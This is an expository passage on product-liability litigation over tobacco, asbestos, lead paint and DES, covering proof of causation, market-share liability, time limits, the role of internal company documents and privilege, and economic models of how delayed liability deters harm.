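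Some courts consider this kind of evidence without requiring a relative risk of 2. A federal judge in New Jersey wrote in 2002 that the figure was one piece of evidence and not "a password to a finding of causation". *Causality and Association* (2007) reports that an Australian court considering whether asbestos had caused a kidney cancer held that judges must actually be persuaded, and that this is not a mechanical exercise in probability. Small relative risks still warrant caution. Some epidemiologists hesitate to infer any causal link from a figure below 2 or even 3, because a hidden difference between the groups could easily produce a figure that small.

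South Korean courts have been much stricter, even where the relative risk is high. In 2014 the country's public health insurer sued three groups of tobacco companies for about 53 billion won it had spent on 3,465 people with cancer of the lung or larynx. Each patient had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 20 years. The manufacturer was also known, since Seoul High Court's *2020NA2047374 Claim for Damages* (2026) records the insurer's finding that all of them had smoked cigarettes from one company, KT&G.

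The High Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to the summary by Tobacco Control Laws, the court held that studies of groups were not enough and that the insurer had to prove causation for each patient. It also ruled that the insurer's spending on treatment was not a loss the companies had caused, because the insurer had a legal duty to pay. The American state settlements had left that question open.

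Broadbent criticises the reasoning on causation, which the Korean Supreme Court had used in a 2014 smokers' case. That court distinguished "specific" diseases, which have one clear cause, from "non-specific" ones such as lung cancer, and held that a statistical link does not prove the cause of a non-specific disease while another risk factor remains possible. Broadbent objects that this requires certainty, when the standard in civil law is only probability. The criticism is persuasive for heavy smokers. Their group did include coal miners and asbestos factory managers, whose cases deserved individual attention, but a second exposure does not remove a tenfold risk from cigarettes. The insurer's case is now before the Supreme Court. Edaily's *담배가 폐암 일으킨다는데…담배소송 13년째 쟁점은 ‘인과관계 입증’* (2026) reports that medical and legal scholars want the judges to give more weight to epidemiology, because doctors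 cannot directly observe what caused one patient's cancer.

### Signature diseases

This difficulty mostly disappears with a signature disease, which almost nobody develops without a particular exposure. The ordinary rate is close to zero, so the relative risk is very high and the formula approaches 100%. Asbestosis is a signature disease of asbestos by definition. Mesothelioma comes close, and the UK Supreme Court has said that asbestos causes most cases and "possibly" all of them. A mesothelioma patient who proves that she breathed asbestos therefore does not need to argue about whether her risk doubled.

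Defence lawyers contest this more than they used to. Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026), a blog post by a defence-side lawyer, calls the idea that mesothelioma is a signature disease "discredited" and cites research on families with inherited mutations that predispose them to it. *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, on the same blog, argues that many recent plaintiffs had little or no exposure, unlike the insulation workers who worked in asbestos dust for thirty years. Genetic causes are a serious possibility for a patient with hardly any exposure. But that argument would not have helped the companies that sold insulation to Clarence Borel, because a mutation can make a person more vulnerable to asbestos without being the only cause of the disease.

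Doctors also have to diagnose the signature disease correctly. Asbestosis can look like other kinds of lung scarring, and Schachtman Law argues that calling it a signature disease assumes what is in dispute. The 2004 rereading of asbestos plaintiffs' X-rays showed how much a diagnosis can depend on who makes it.

### Dividing the bill by market share

Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers blamed their cancers on DES, a synthetic hormone that their mothers had taken while pregnant with them. Doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriages. Several companies had sold the drug, and the daughters could not find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. Under the ordinary rules, that would have defeated their claims against every company.

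In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled four to three that women who said they were injured by DES, a drug their mothers took while pregnant, could sue its manufacturers without knowing which one had made the pills. The court created market-share liability, under which each company pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the drug's sales. A company avoids liability if it proves that it could not have made the pills the plaintiff's mother took.

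Suppose three companies sold all the DES in a state, with A holding 50% of the market, B 30% and C 20%. A woman proves $1 million in damages but cannot identify the manufacturer. She collects $500,000 from A, $300,000 from B and $200,000 from C, so at least two of them pay for an injury they did not cause. But if 1,000 women sue with equal injuries, A's pills probably harmed about 500 of them, and A pays $500 million. That is roughly what A would have paid if every woman could identify the manufacturer, because the errors in individual cases largely cancel out.

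They cancel out only if the products were equally dangerous and the shares are accurate. If C's pills were four times as likely to cause cancer as the others, C's fifth of the market caused half of the injuries, but C still pays for only a fifth. If C has gone bankrupt, either the victims go without its $200,000 or A and B pay more than their shares. The method suits DES fairly well because its manufacturers sold the same chemical for the same purpose. It does not suit asbestos products, since loose pipe insulation releases far more dust than a gasket that seals the fibres inside another material. Lead pigment was interchangeable, but if nobody can date the paint, as in Monica Santiago's case, nobody knows which year's shares to use. Wisconsin's rule in the Thomas case avoided calculating market shares.

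### The British rule for mesothelioma

British judges faced a similar problem in claims against employers. A man might have breathed asbestos for equal periods at two workplaces, because both employers were careless, and then developed mesothelioma. Doctors could not tell whether one fibre or many had started the cancer. If one fibre was enough, each employer had a 50% chance of being responsible, which falls just short of "more likely than not". He would lose against both, although one of them had certainly given him the disease.

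The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this result in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002). It held an employer liable if its carelessness had materially increased the risk of mesothelioma, even if nobody could prove that its own fibres had started the disease. The ruling went further than *Borel*, where each exposure could have added to the damage.

It was less clear how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each owed damages only in proportion to its share of the risk, so an employer responsible for ten of thirty years of equal exposure would pay a third. Since many old employers had closed, victims often stood to lose most of their damages. Within months, Parliament reversed this part of the ruling for mesothelioma, so any one careless employer now owes the full amount.

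The UK Supreme Court later applied the rule to a woman whose only known careless employer had added about 18% to the risk she faced from asbestos in the general air. With a relative risk of 1.18, the formula gives a probability of 15%. The employer argued that it was not liable because it had not doubled her risk, but the court unanimously ruled against it. *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that the Court of Appeal had accepted any increase in risk that was more than minimal. A court in a state that requires a relative risk above 2 would have awarded nothing on the same facts.

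### Why many courts refuse

Both rules can make a defendant pay for an injury it did not cause. Many judges think this changes the basic idea of tort law, and that a legislature should make that change if anyone does. The highest courts of Iowa (1986) and Illinois (1990) rejected market-share liability even for DES, where the case for it is strongest. *Sindell v. Abbott Labs*, a critical article in the *California Law Review*, argued that the California court had relied on doubtful factual assumptions and had not considered the social costs of its rule. A drug company that expects to pay for injuries from other companies' pills may stop making a useful drug or charge more for it.

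Judges also worry about how far such rules would extend. The judges in *Fairchild* each described the limits of their decision slightly differently. Three years later, the House of Lords narrowly refused to hold doctors generally liable for making a bad outcome more likely. If increasing a risk were always enough, many people could sue over illnesses they would have had anyway.

These objections are strongest when the evidence is weak. They have the least force in a case like that of the two employers, where the court knows that a careless defendant caused the injury but not which one. Under the ordinary rule, the careless employers pay nothing and the blameless worker bears the whole loss. Leaving the problem to the legislature has the same effect until the legislature acts.

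### Time limits that start before the illness

Every American state limits how long people have to sue, commonly to two or three years for personal injuries. If that period starts at exposure, it is almost impossible to sue over a disease that takes decades to appear. An insulation worker who first breathed asbestos in 1950 and left the trade in 1960 would have had until about 1963 to sue for a cancer that appeared in 1988.

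The discovery rule solves this problem by starting the limitation period when the victim knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. The worker with cancer in 1988 could then sue until about 1991, but the company could still dispute when he should have known. If he had been short of breath since 1984, it would argue that a reasonable person would have seen a doctor and asked about asbestos, which would make his claim late by 1988. The rule also pushed asbestos workers with harmless scarring to sue early.

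A statute of repose sets a final deadline that runs from the sale or the harmful act, whether or not anyone is ill yet. Under a ten-year statute, all claims over insulation sold in 1950 would end in 1960. Legislatures pass such laws because witnesses die, records disappear, and companies and their insurers want to know when their liability ends. These are real concerns, and lead paint shows how poor the evidence can become. But mesothelioma seems not to appear within ten years of first exposure, so a ten-year limit counted from that exposure would exclude practically every patient, however promptly they sued. A new European Union rule allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, which is still too short for most people with mesothelioma.

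Some countries combine the two kinds of limit. In South Korea, a claim normally expires three years after the victim learns of the wrong or ten years after it happened, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court orders Nippon Steel to pay* (2026). The country's top court still ordered the Japanese steel company to compensate the family of a man it had put to forced labour in 1942. The court reasoned that the time limit starts only once the obstacles that kept victims from suing are gone. The man had died in 1989, thirty years before his children sued.

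A legislature can also reopen expired claims by passing a revival law. New York did this in 1986, when it adopted a discovery rule for harmful substances and gave people one year to sue if their claims over DES, asbestos or three other substances had expired. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), the state's highest court upheld the law and adopted a version of market-share liability stricter than California's. Under this version, a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay its share even if it can prove that it did not make the plaintiff's pills. The plaintiffs needed both changes because their claims had expired and they could not identify the manufacturers.

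Companies object that reviving expired claims is unfair, because they may have thrown away records or let insurance lapse after the old deadline passed. Some state constitutions prohibit revival for that reason. Even where revival is lawful, it cannot bring back a company that has dissolved, and victims need enough political support to get a law passed.

### Suing before the illness appears

Suing late is so difficult that an exposed person might do better to sue before falling ill. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a New York railway, tried this after breathing dust from asbestos insulation at work. He took a class on the dangers of asbestos and became afraid, with some reason, that he would get cancer. Regular medical checks had found no disease, but he sued his employer for the distress and for the cost of future checks.

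In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that a railway worker without symptoms cannot recover damages for fear of developing a disease under the federal law that governs such claims. It also refused to order a lump sum for medical checks. The justices worried that tens of millions of Americans might have had enough contact with some dangerous substance to bring similar claims, and that paying healthy people could leave less for those who were ill. Experience with the asbestos trusts had already shown that this could happen.

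The second part of Buckley's claim is known as medical monitoring, and states do not have to follow the Supreme Court's decision on it, which interpreted a federal law. Courts in New Jersey, California and West Virginia have allowed such claims. The law firm Steptoe explains what a plaintiff generally has to prove:

- The defendant's wrongdoing exposed her to a significant amount of a hazardous substance.
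- The exposure significantly increased her risk of a serious disease that appears late.
- She reasonably needs regular medical tests that she would not otherwise have needed.

She does not have to prove that she will become ill or that her risk has doubled. The company starts paying while the product may still be on sale, and the tests may catch a disease early enough to treat it. That is a large advantage over a claim that has to wait forty years. A claim for testing is worth less where early detection does not help much, and it covers the price of tests, which is far less than the cost of a fatal cancer.

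Many courts have nevertheless followed the Supreme Court's lead. *Two Recent Decisions Advance Post-Buckley Trend Rejecting Medical Monitoring* (Bryant, 2006) describes two rulings from a single month, one from New Jersey and one from a federal court in Texas. The Texas judge predicted that the state's highest court would not recognise such claims. The fear of endless claims is reasonable if exposure alone is enough to bring one, but less convincing if a plaintiff must show that doctors recommend particular tests because of what the defendant did, and if the court pays for the tests as they happen rather than in a lump sum.

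### The main obstacle in each history

Lead paint claims failed mainly because hardly any poisoned children could show who had made the pigment, though some could show that paint had raised the lead in their blood. California's governments succeeded with a claim that did not require them to identify the maker.

Lateness was the greatest obstacle to asbestos claims. Mesothelioma and asbestosis could clearly be traced to asbestos, and *Borel* had largely solved the problem of the unknown maker. But many states counted the time limit from exposure, and many victims who could sue in time became ill after the main manufacturers had gone bankrupt. The women who blame talc for their ovarian cancer instead face the problem of a statistical cause.

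Tobacco fits the pattern least well. Smokers knew their brands, and from 1964 at the latest the relative risk was high enough that smoking had probably caused a typical smoker's lung cancer. Statistical causation was still the largest of the three obstacles, because the companies denied for years that smoking caused disease and then disputed the cause of each smoker's illness. But the cost of suing and the willingness of juries to blame smokers for smoking did more to defeat their claims.

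## Did internal documents win these cases?

Internal documents helped many plaintiffs, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient to win. Clarence Borel's family won before the asbestos companies' private letters surfaced. Rose Cipollone's lawyers had thousands of pages of tobacco company papers and collected nothing. Documents mattered most where a plaintiff had to prove that a company knew of a danger and hid it. They were little help in proving what had made a particular person ill, or whose product had caused the illness.

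Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, who obtained the largest collection of internal documents while representing Minnesota against the tobacco industry, disagree. They write in *Decades of Deceit* (1999) that hiding its papers was the key to the industry's long record of success in court, and that the state could hold the companies accountable only by getting those papers.

### The Sumner Simpson letters

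In 1978 Ron Motley, a South Carolina lawyer, was losing asbestos cases. The Fifth Circuit had rejected the companies' claim that they had only recently learned of the danger, but juries elsewhere still believed it. In a court file in Newark, Motley found a list of exhibits from another worker's lawsuit. The list led him to a carton of papers that had belonged to Sumner Simpson, a former president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, and he got a court order requiring the company to hand them over. Simpson had written to another company's lawyer in 1935, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a Reuters investigation, describes the discovery. Simmons Firm's *The History of Asbestos Litigation* dates it to 1977, perhaps because the New Jersey lawyer who filed the list had seen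 the papers first.

A judge named Price soon ordered a new trial because he thought the letters would probably have changed the jury's verdict, according to a 1978 news report that Common Dreams (2024) reproduced. In his view, they showed "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s" to play down the danger for fear of lawsuits. He also noted that Raybestos-Manhattan and Johns-Manville had exercised editorial control over research they paid for.

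Claims Journal credits the letters with congressional hearings, new safety rules, more victories for workers and scores of bankruptcies. That probably overstates their effect. Plaintiffs were already collecting money from Johns-Manville, whose lawyers counted $5.3 million in awards and settlements by the end of 1977, and the great surge in claims came with the mass screenings of the 1980s. The evidence for a political effect is better. The industry was lobbying for a law that would have made the government pay some workers' claims. Motley gave the letters to a member of Congress, and George Miller, a California Democrat, featured them in hearings within months. A former member of Miller's staff told Reuters that the letters undercut the lobbying, and the bill never advanced.

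### How tobacco companies kept their files closed

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. Without it, people might hide awkward facts from their lawyers and get worse advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, especially their opinions and strategy. Neither rule is meant to cover ordinary science, so a laboratory report does not become protected because someone sends a copy to the legal department.

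The tobacco companies acted as though internal documents could win cases against them. They had promised the public independent research, and set up a body that became the Council for Tobacco Research to fund it. But industry lawyers chose some of the council's studies, which the council called special projects. If the council's scientific director disliked a proposal, the lawyers could pay for it separately as a "lawyers' special project", and the industry then claimed that the results were privileged. Ciresi and colleagues describe a 1955 report, "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", by Alan Rodgman, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds. The company's list of withheld documents described it only as confidential information to help its lawyers give advice on "a smoking and health issue", and no opponent saw the report for 43 years.

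Philip Morris did some of its most sensitive research in Cologne, Germany. One of its senior officers described the city as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". When Minnesota asked for the files, the company argued that it did not have to search the files of foreign affiliates that were not parties to the case. The judge called this "an egregious attempt to hide information".

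People working for the industry explained the reasons for this. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer, warned Brown & Williamson that a plaintiff who could show that the company knew smoking was dangerous would "substantially prove a case" for compensation and might also win punitive damages. In 1976 S.J. Green, a scientist at British American Tobacco, wrote that the companies denied the general claim that smoking causes disease because they hoped to avoid liability in particular cases.

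Some papers may not have survived. British American Tobacco became very worried in the mid-1980s that opponents would use its research files in court, according to a legal filing on the website of the U.S. Department of Justice. At a 1986 meeting, its staff and lawyers agreed on a "spring clean" of loose papers at the research centre, which could include destroying drafts. The chairman did not want it to look as if the company had adopted a destruction policy only once a lawsuit became likely. At R.J. Reynolds, someone offered to remove reports from the research files if the company's defence required it, and suggested "misinterpretation of data" as a reason to give. These notes do not show how much anyone destroyed, but the surviving record may be less damaging to the companies than the full one would have been.

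Under the crime-fraud exception, privilege does not protect communications in which a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. But the opponent must produce evidence of the fraud before seeing the documents that would best prove it, so courts require only a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to support the accusation if nobody rebuts it.

In 1992 Judge H. Lee Sarokin found that the plaintiff in *Haines v. Liggett Group* had met this standard. He wrote that the tobacco industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". An appeals court set aside his ruling on procedural grounds and removed him from the case, partly because of such remarks. The plaintiff's law firm, exhausted and short of money, asked to withdraw before any court had settled the privilege claims. The exception could have opened the files in the early 1990s only if a plaintiff could afford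 to continue the case.

### The Brown & Williamson papers

Merrell Williams bypassed the privilege by smuggling papers out of a law office. He was an ailing smoker and a paralegal at a Louisville firm that represented Brown & Williamson, where he helped catalogue the tobacco company's documents. PBS reports that what he read outraged him. The firm sued him in September 1993, as Judge Silberman recounts in a later appeal. By the following spring, copies of about 4,000 pages had reached members of Congress, journalists and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz received his in a box from a sender using the name "Mr. Butts", after a talking cigarette in a comic strip.

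The papers suggested that Brown & Williamson had known since at least 1963 that smoking was dangerous and addictive. That year its general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Tobacco companies continued to deny both points publicly for decades.

Brown & Williamson tried to get the papers back. It obtained subpoenas requiring two congressmen to bring their copies to its lawyers' offices and answer questions there. In *Maddox v. Williams*, Judge Greene (1994) ruled for the congressmen, mainly because the Constitution protects legislators' investigations from this kind of interference. He added that a company could otherwise suppress evidence of almost any public danger by calling it stolen property. The company also sued to remove the papers from the university but lost in the California courts (UCSF Library). The library put the papers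 online.

McDermott, who represented R.J. Reynolds, gives a much less flattering account of Williams in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine* (2002). He writes that Williams stole the papers, tried to extort money from Brown & Williamson and defied a court order, and that lawyers suing the industry later gave him a job and helped him buy a house and a boat. McDermott has a point that clients will confide less in their lawyers if a theft can end the privilege, but Williams's motives do not change what Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963.

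### Liggett breaks ranks

Liggett was the smallest of the major cigarette manufacturers and the weakest financially. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, feared that losing to a single state would bankrupt it. In 1996 he settled with five states for less than $26 million, according to Frontline, an American documentary series. A year later he was worried again and wanted a deal that would also cover individual smokers' claims. This time, by Frontline's account, the states asked for confessions and documents.

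They got both on 20 March 1997. Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry marketed cigarettes to minors. It also promised to help the states and private lawyers sue the other manufacturers (Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*).

The other companies went to court to stop Liggett from handing over papers about their joint discussions. Business Insurance's *Tobacco company breaks ranks* (1997) mentions that the manufacturers had signed a joint defence agreement. Such an agreement lets companies facing the same lawsuits share confidential material, but none may waive legal privilege without the others' consent. The companies objected on this ground to the release of about 2,400 Liggett documents, and a Minnesota judge had to decide whether the crime-fraud exception applied to those documents.

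The industry's silence had depended on every company cooperating, and the company that broke it was the one least able to survive losing a case. LeBow settled because the states' lawsuits frightened him, so here the litigation brought out the documents.

### Thirty-five million pages

When Minnesota sued in August 1994, many lawyers thought the search for documents was over. Robert Rabin, a historian of tobacco litigation, had written two years earlier that more lawsuits might uncover "egregious evidence of a cover-up" but probably would not. The companies offered Minnesota the papers they had produced in earlier cases. Minnesota refused, and the figures that Ciresi and colleagues give for some of the companies show why:

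| Company | Pages produced before the Minnesota case | Pages produced in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| British American Tobacco | None | Several million |

Minnesota obtained about 35 million pages in all, too many for its lawyers to simply read. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick calculated that five lawyers reading a page a minute, twelve hours a day, would need nine years for the nine million pages he then expected. The companies' lawyers had already built indexes, and R.J. Reynolds alone claimed to have spent $90 million on its own. The companies first told the court that they had no indexes, and then that the indexes were work product. Fitzpatrick ordered them to release only the neutral details in the indexes, such as dates, authors and titles. That dispute took sixteen months and went as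 far as the US Supreme Court.

The companies also claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents. R.J. Reynolds described over 6,800 of them with phrases no more informative than "scientific research". In May 1997 Fitzpatrick found a *prima facie* case that the companies had used lawyers to hide what they knew about health. *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes his reasoning that a company with a duty to disclose a hazard cannot escape that duty by claiming privilege. Checking every document would have taken one lawyer more than six years, so Fitzpatrick had them sorted into categories by subject. Mark Gehan, a lawyer he appointed as special master, would examine samples and recommend which categories to release.

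McDermott calls this "crude butchery". Gehan sampled 834 documents, less than half of one percent, and Philip Morris had about three hours to defend 175 of them, or roughly a minute each. Fitzpatrick acknowledged that some properly privileged documents would be disclosed along with the rest. McDermott's complaint is serious, because a sample can show that many privilege claims in a category are bad without identifying the good ones.

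The companies had done a lot to create the problem, though. They claimed privilege in bulk and refused to propose categories of their own. They called only one witness at an earlier hearing on the Liggett papers, although they could have called as many as they liked. Gehan also upheld privilege in most categories, including those on advertising and children (Minnesota Daily's *Special master rules tobacco industry documents*). Sampling was defensible with a trial approaching and strong evidence of abuse, but it exposed some legitimate secrets.

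On 6 April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the companies gave Minnesota about 39,000 documents that they had withheld as privileged, roughly a sixth of the total. A month later, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating, the industry settled. Minnesota was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years, and a health insurer that had sued alongside it was to receive $469 million.

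The companies had already agreed to the failed national plan and settled with three other states before opponents first saw these papers in April 1998. The papers therefore cannot directly explain those deals, and the timing is weaker evidence for the power of documents than it looks. Fear of disclosure might explain the deals, since the companies knew what was in their own files and Minnesota had millions of other pages by 1997. The states' other advantages over individual smokers might also explain them.

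The settlements made the internal documents public. Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, reports that the UCSF archive has grown from 1,381 Brown & Williamson documents to more than 24 million from several industries. A lawyer suing a cigarette manufacturer today can start with evidence that Otto Pritchard's lawyers never had in the 1950s and 1960s.

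### Protective orders and sealed files

Motley found his list in 1978 because the federal rules then required lawyers to file much of what they obtained in pre-trial disclosure, and anyone could read the filings. Two kinds of court order can prevent such access. A protective order restricts what a party may do with the other side's papers, such as showing them to a journalist or another lawyer. A sealing order stops the public from reading papers filed with the court. If the case then settles, as most do, the evidence may never become public.

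Protective orders were uncommon in the 1970s. In 1984 the US Supreme Court upheld one in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*, a dispute over a religious group's membership list. Justice Lewis Powell, a former director of Philip Morris, wrote in the opinion that pre-trial testimony is not a public part of a civil trial. Three years later, a defence lawyers' association advised its members to seek protective orders even when they had no special reason for confidentiality. Since 2000, the federal rules have barred lawyers from filing most disclosure material with the court.

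Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of injury lawsuits from the previous twenty years. Judges had sealed information about public health and safety in about half of them, usually without giving the explanation the law requires. The lobbyist Al Cortese, who spent years defending such secrecy, told Reuters that a company's files are private even when they are part of a court case. Companies also argue that publicity about unproven accusations is unfairly damaging. In 1991 the law professor Arthur Miller pointed out that critics had anecdotes but no data showing widespread harm.

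Secret recipes and customer lists deserve protection, but safety tests are different because other people may still be using the product. A Senate bill to limit secrecy in such cases failed by two votes in 1994, and later versions have failed too. An asbestos lawyer in Motley's position today probably would not find the list, and if he obtained the letters, he might not be allowed to share them.

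### Winning without the papers and losing with them

*Borel* is the clearest evidence that plaintiffs did not need internal documents. The Simpson letters would have made the companies look worse, but the family won without them, using published research to prove a claim that did not depend on what any executive privately believed.

*Cipollone* is some evidence that documents alone were not enough. Rose Cipollone's lawyers obtained thousands of pages of tobacco papers, the first significant disclosure of such papers, to prove a conspiracy to hide the dangers. The jury rejected the conspiracy claim and put most of the blame on Cipollone. Ciresi and colleagues would answer that the most damaging papers, including most of those on nicotine, were still hidden in 1988. That is a fair reply, because the jury saw only a small part of what Minnesota later obtained.

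Internal documents did not guarantee a win for plaintiffs in the Florida cases that followed *Engle*. The companies could no longer dispute concealment, and their archives were open, but they could still contest each smoker's own case, and they won as many verdicts as they lost.

Ciresi and colleagues also claim that company papers "surely would have changed the verdict" in *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 1960 trial that the industry won. The judge thought it won because the jury did not believe smoking had caused the plaintiff's cancer. In 1953, R.J. Reynolds scientist Claude Teague had reviewed the research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three British scientists toured American tobacco companies and research centres and found that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

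That evidence would have made it much harder for a jury to accept the industry's denials, so documents can help prove general causation. But "surely" is still too strong, because neither paper could show that smoking had caused this man's cancer, or prove what the companies knew in the 1930s and 1940s, when the first people to sue did much of their smoking.

Lead paint plaintiffs also had internal documents. The Lead Industries Association, a trade body founded in 1928, discussed childhood poisoning in its internal records. Lawyers obtained these records through lawsuits, and Markowitz and Rosner used them in *Deceit and Denial*. The records did not help identify whose pigment was on a child's wall, and no memo could have met the Rhode Island court's requirement that the companies still control the pigment when it hurt someone.

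Old documents also need interpretation, and the historians who testified about lead paint disagreed. Schachtman Law's *State of the Art*, on a defence-side blog, dismisses Rosner as a paid and politically biased witness. Both sides hired historians, so payment alone is a poor reason to prefer either account. A jury that hears experts disagree may not treat a damning letter as conclusive.

In a Los Angeles talc trial in June 2026, the families' lawyer argued that decades-old company documents proved Johnson & Johnson had hidden asbestos in its talc (Law360's *'This Is Their Document'*). The company's lawyer replied that this would have required a vast worldwide conspiracy, which "doesn't make sense" (Law360's *No 'Conspiracy To Hide Asbestos' In Talc, J&J Atty Tells Jury*). The jury cleared the company, perhaps because it doubted that the talc contained asbestos, or that talc caused these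 cancers. It is not possible to tell which from the verdict alone.

The contrast with mesothelioma suggests that causation matters a great deal. Patients with either disease can use Johnson & Johnson's old test records, but the company had already settled nearly all the mesothelioma suits, in which causation is easier to prove. Even in a mesothelioma suit, documents may not be enough. The Plymouth jury accepted that a warning was missing, but not that the powder had caused the cancer.

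### What the papers changed

Internal documents were most valuable where the law required proof of actual knowledge. In the California lead paint case, warnings that the Lead Industries Association gave its members in the 1930s helped meet that requirement. But even there, the appeals court also relied on evidence that had been public at the time.

A company's knowledge also matters for punitive damages. In two asbestos cases before Judge Ackerman in 1982, the plaintiffs planned to support their punitive damages claims with the Simpson papers and the minutes of an industry association. Raybestos-Manhattan asked him either to reject those claims before trial or to try them separately. A company has good reason to want a separate trial, because a jury that has read such documents may be less willing to believe the company's witnesses on anything else.

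The tobacco industry's internal documents also weakened the argument that smokers had freely chosen the risk. An employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote in 1980 that its lawyers regarded addiction as an opponent's strongest weapon. "We can't defend continued smoking as free choice if the person was 'addicted'," the employee explained. Smokers' lawyers could now answer the free-choice argument with the industry's own words, though the Florida results show that juries still took personal responsibility into account.

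The documents may have affected politics more than they affected any jury. C. Everett Koop, a former US Surgeon General, argued in early 1998 that the growing disclosures had made policies possible that people once thought impossible, and that Congress should make no concessions to the industry. The national plan that would have protected the companies from class actions failed that year. Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco*, a blog post, argues that lawsuits, journalism, public health campaigns and regulation each failed alone and worked only together. The history of tobacco largely supports this, though that makes it hard to say how much any one of them contributed.

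Plaintiffs who were already in a strong position were also better able to obtain documents. Minnesota obtained its 35 million pages because it could pay lawyers through nearly four years of motions and appeals, while the firm behind *Cipollone* and *Haines* ran out of money with the privilege claims unresolved. Except for the papers that Merrell Williams smuggled out, the largest disclosures went to plaintiffs who already posed a serious threat to the companies.

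## Did liability that came decades late change what companies did?

Liability changed these companies' behavior, but late, and usually less than regulation, taxes or publicity did. American asbestos use peaked in 1973, the year of the *Borel* decision, and fear of lawsuits probably sped up its decline. Smoking fell after the 1998 settlement partly because the settlement raised cigarette prices. Manufacturers stopped selling lead paint for homes decades before any jury found against them.

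### Why the threat of a lawsuit can be too weak

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does has a reason to prevent that harm whenever prevention is cheaper. The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this way of controlling risk with government safety rules. He argued that the choice between them depends on four things:

- Companies may know more about the risk than regulators do. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
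- A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes.
- Its victims may never sue.
- Lawsuits and regulation both cost money to run, and one may cost much more than the other.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the problems of limited assets and missing lawsuits into a formula. A company facing liability chooses its precautions to minimise this total:

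cost of precautions + chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × min(harm, assets)

The last term is the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. The best level of precaution for society minimises the same total, but with the harm counted in full and not discounted for the chance that no one sues. So the company takes too little care unless a lawsuit is certain and its assets cover the harm.

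Suppose a factory has a 3% chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm, and an $800,000 device would cut the chance to 1%. The device is worth buying because it prevents $2 million of expected harm. But if the company owns only $30 million, the device lowers its expected payments by 2% of $30 million, or $600,000, so the company saves money by not buying it. If victims sue only half the time, the device lowers the company's expected payments by $300,000.

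That calculation assumes strict liability. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that negligence law gives a company that cannot pay in full a stronger incentive to take care. If installing the device counts as reasonable care, a company that installs it owes nothing even when the accident happens. The device then saves the company the full 3% of $30 million, or $900,000, and is worth buying. If victims sue only half the time, the saving drops to $450,000 and this advantage disappears.

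A judgment-proof company may also take on activities that it should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy liability insurance. For example, someone with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay.

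Safety rules work even if nobody sues and the company has no money. But a regulator who cannot tell the more dangerous factories from the safer ones must set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. In Shavell's model, it is therefore usually best to use both rules and liability. The rules set a minimum, and fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than that. Liability adds nothing if lawsuits are so unlikely, or companies' assets so small, that no company does more than the rules require.

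Shavell singled out health and environmental risks as cases where victims may not sue, because the harm can be hard to trace or spread over many people. Tobacco, asbestos and lead paint fit that description. They were also hard to regulate, because manufacturers often knew more about the dangers than officials did.

### What a payment twenty years away is worth

Shavell's formula leaves out time. A rough measure of the deterrent a company faces, valued at the moment its product injures people, is:

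deterrent = p × min(H, A) / (1 + r)^L

Here p is the chance that a court will hold the company liable, H is the harm, A is the company's assets when it has to pay, L is the legal lag in years, and r is the company's discount rate, which is roughly the return it can earn on its money. At 7% a year, $1 grows to about $3.87 in twenty years, so a company that will owe $3.87 then can cover it by investing $1 today.

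Suppose a company with $4 billion of assets sells a product that does $10 billion of harm, and has a 50% chance of having to pay after 20 years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the deterrent is 0.5 × $4 billion / 3.87, or about $0.52 billion. The company has a financial reason to spend up to that amount on preventing the harm, or about 5 cents for each dollar of damage.

In this example, the lag weakens the deterrent more than any other factor. Without the lag, the deterrent would be $2 billion. With the lag, it would rise only to $1.29 billion if the company had enough assets to pay in full, or to $1.03 billion if liability were certain. If the lag were four years, roughly what Clarence Borel's family faced between his diagnosis and the appeal, the deterrent would be about $1.53 billion.

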